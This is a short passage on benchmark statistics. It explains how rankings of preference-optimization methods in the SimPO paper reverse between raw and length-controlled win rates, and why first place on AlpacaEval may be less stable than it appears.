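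Methods with similar scores can change places after a small adjustment, and sampling error can reorder them even when the statistic stays the same. Most of the reversals between raw and length-controlled win rates in the SimPO paper involve methods with similar scores.

Changing the statistic appears to reverse the order of between one in seven and one in four pairs of preference-optimization methods applied to the same starting model. This estimate comes from nine methods in one 2024 paper, so it is not a reliable rate for the field. It also covers only two changes of statistic. Other changes, such as from the mean to a tail average or from a failure rate to a survival time, could reverse more pairs or fewer.

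First place may also be less stable than the AlpacaEval results suggest. Researchers usually publish a new method when it leads on the benchmark's main measures, so SimPO's lead on both win rates is not surprising. On the six accuracy tests, SimPO did not have the highest mean for any of the four starting models, and the leader changed with the statistic for two of those models.
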